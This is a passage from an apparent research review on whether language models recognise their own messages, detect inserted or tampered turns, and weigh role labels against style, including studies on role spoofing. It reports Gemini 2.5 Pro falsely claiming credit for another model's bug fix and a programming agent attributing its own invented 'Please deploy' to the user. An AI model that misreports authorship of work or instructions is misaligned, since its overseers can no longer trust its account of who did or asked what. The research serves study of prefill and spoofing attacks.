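| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55 | 57 | 46 | 49 |

Claude Opus 4.5 could seem much better or much worse than Opus 4.6, depending on how the question was worded. Scores also depended on the kind of conversation. With the standard question, GPT-5.2 scored 74% on ordinary chats, while Claude Opus 4.5 scored 52%.

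Some correct answers had little to do with recognizing authorship. In one test, the software had added hidden tags to messages by GPT-5.2, and Claude Opus 4.5 cited the tags as evidence that it hadn't written the messages. Some models also tended to claim successful work as their own. After reading how Claude Sonnet 4.5 had fixed a bug, Gemini 2.5 Pro claimed the work and added, "I remember the whole thinking process."

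Wang, Mahajan and colleagues compared 14 models on the same 198 conversations, after replacing one assistant message in some of them. The models rated how likely a particular message was to have come from a different source. Given one replaced and one original message, Claude Opus 4.6 would rate the replaced one higher about 80% of the time, and GPT-4.1 Mini 34% of the time. Guessing would give 50%. The tested models hadn't written the original messages either, so this measures their ability to notice an odd message rather than to recognize their own.

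Models rarely used this ability unless prompted to check for tampering. When asked only to continue the conversation, every model mentioned possible tampering in fewer than 1% of cases. A model that doesn't object to a prefill may therefore still be able to detect it.

### Why labels and style can both matter

The role label can influence a model even if the model doesn't recognize the text as its own. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) found that models judge the same work more leniently when its place in the conversation marks it as their own.

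The label's influence seems to conflict with what Ye and colleagues found with role probes, where a passage's style mattered more than its label. Both studies tested gpt-oss-20b, so a difference between models can't explain the conflict.

A single model can produce both results because the tests differed in how strongly style competed with the label. Li and colleagues kept the text neutral and changed only its label and the formatting that comes with it, so even a weak effect of the label could decide the answer. Ye and colleagues used text whose strong style conflicted with the label. In the simplified model of cues described earlier, suppose the label has a weight of 1 and style a weight of 2, leaving position aside. With neutral text, style contributes nothing and the label decides the answer. If the label points to the user and the style to the assistant, the score is 1 − 2 = −1, and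 the answer follows the style.

Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence in *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs*, where they asked models who had sent a particular message. They tested misleading content and misleading structure separately, and the structure tests used text that didn't suggest any role. Both often led models to name the wrong speaker, but some models relied more on content and others more on structure. The researchers attribute this to content and structure agreeing in ordinary training data, as in the simplified model.

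This may help explain why a programming agent attributes its own invented "Please deploy" to the user. The sentence sounds like something a user would write, even under the assistant label. One could test this by repeating Li and colleagues' label swap with messages written in distinctly user-like and assistant-like styles. If the self-index still followed the label but the model named the wrong author, the error would be in how the model uses the self-index. If the self-index followed the style, the model would already have confused the speakers internally.

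### What remains unknown about closed models

Finding or editing a self-index requires access to a model's activations, which outside researchers don't have for commercial models such as Claude and GPT. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues could therefore show that some of these models detect inserted text, but not how they do it. Li and colleagues' results can't explain this either, because even Qwen models with the same architecture differed.

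Researchers could still ask closed models who wrote a message, or have them play the guessing game, because both tests need only the model's replies. If a closed model passed, the pattern in open models would suggest that it has a self-index, but wouldn't prove it. Failure would be even weaker evidence that it lacks one, because six of the open models had a self-index and still didn't recognize their own messages. Developers of closed models could check for a self-index directly by running the full test. They would need to check the template as carefully as with Qwen, since hidden formatting might reveal the speaker.
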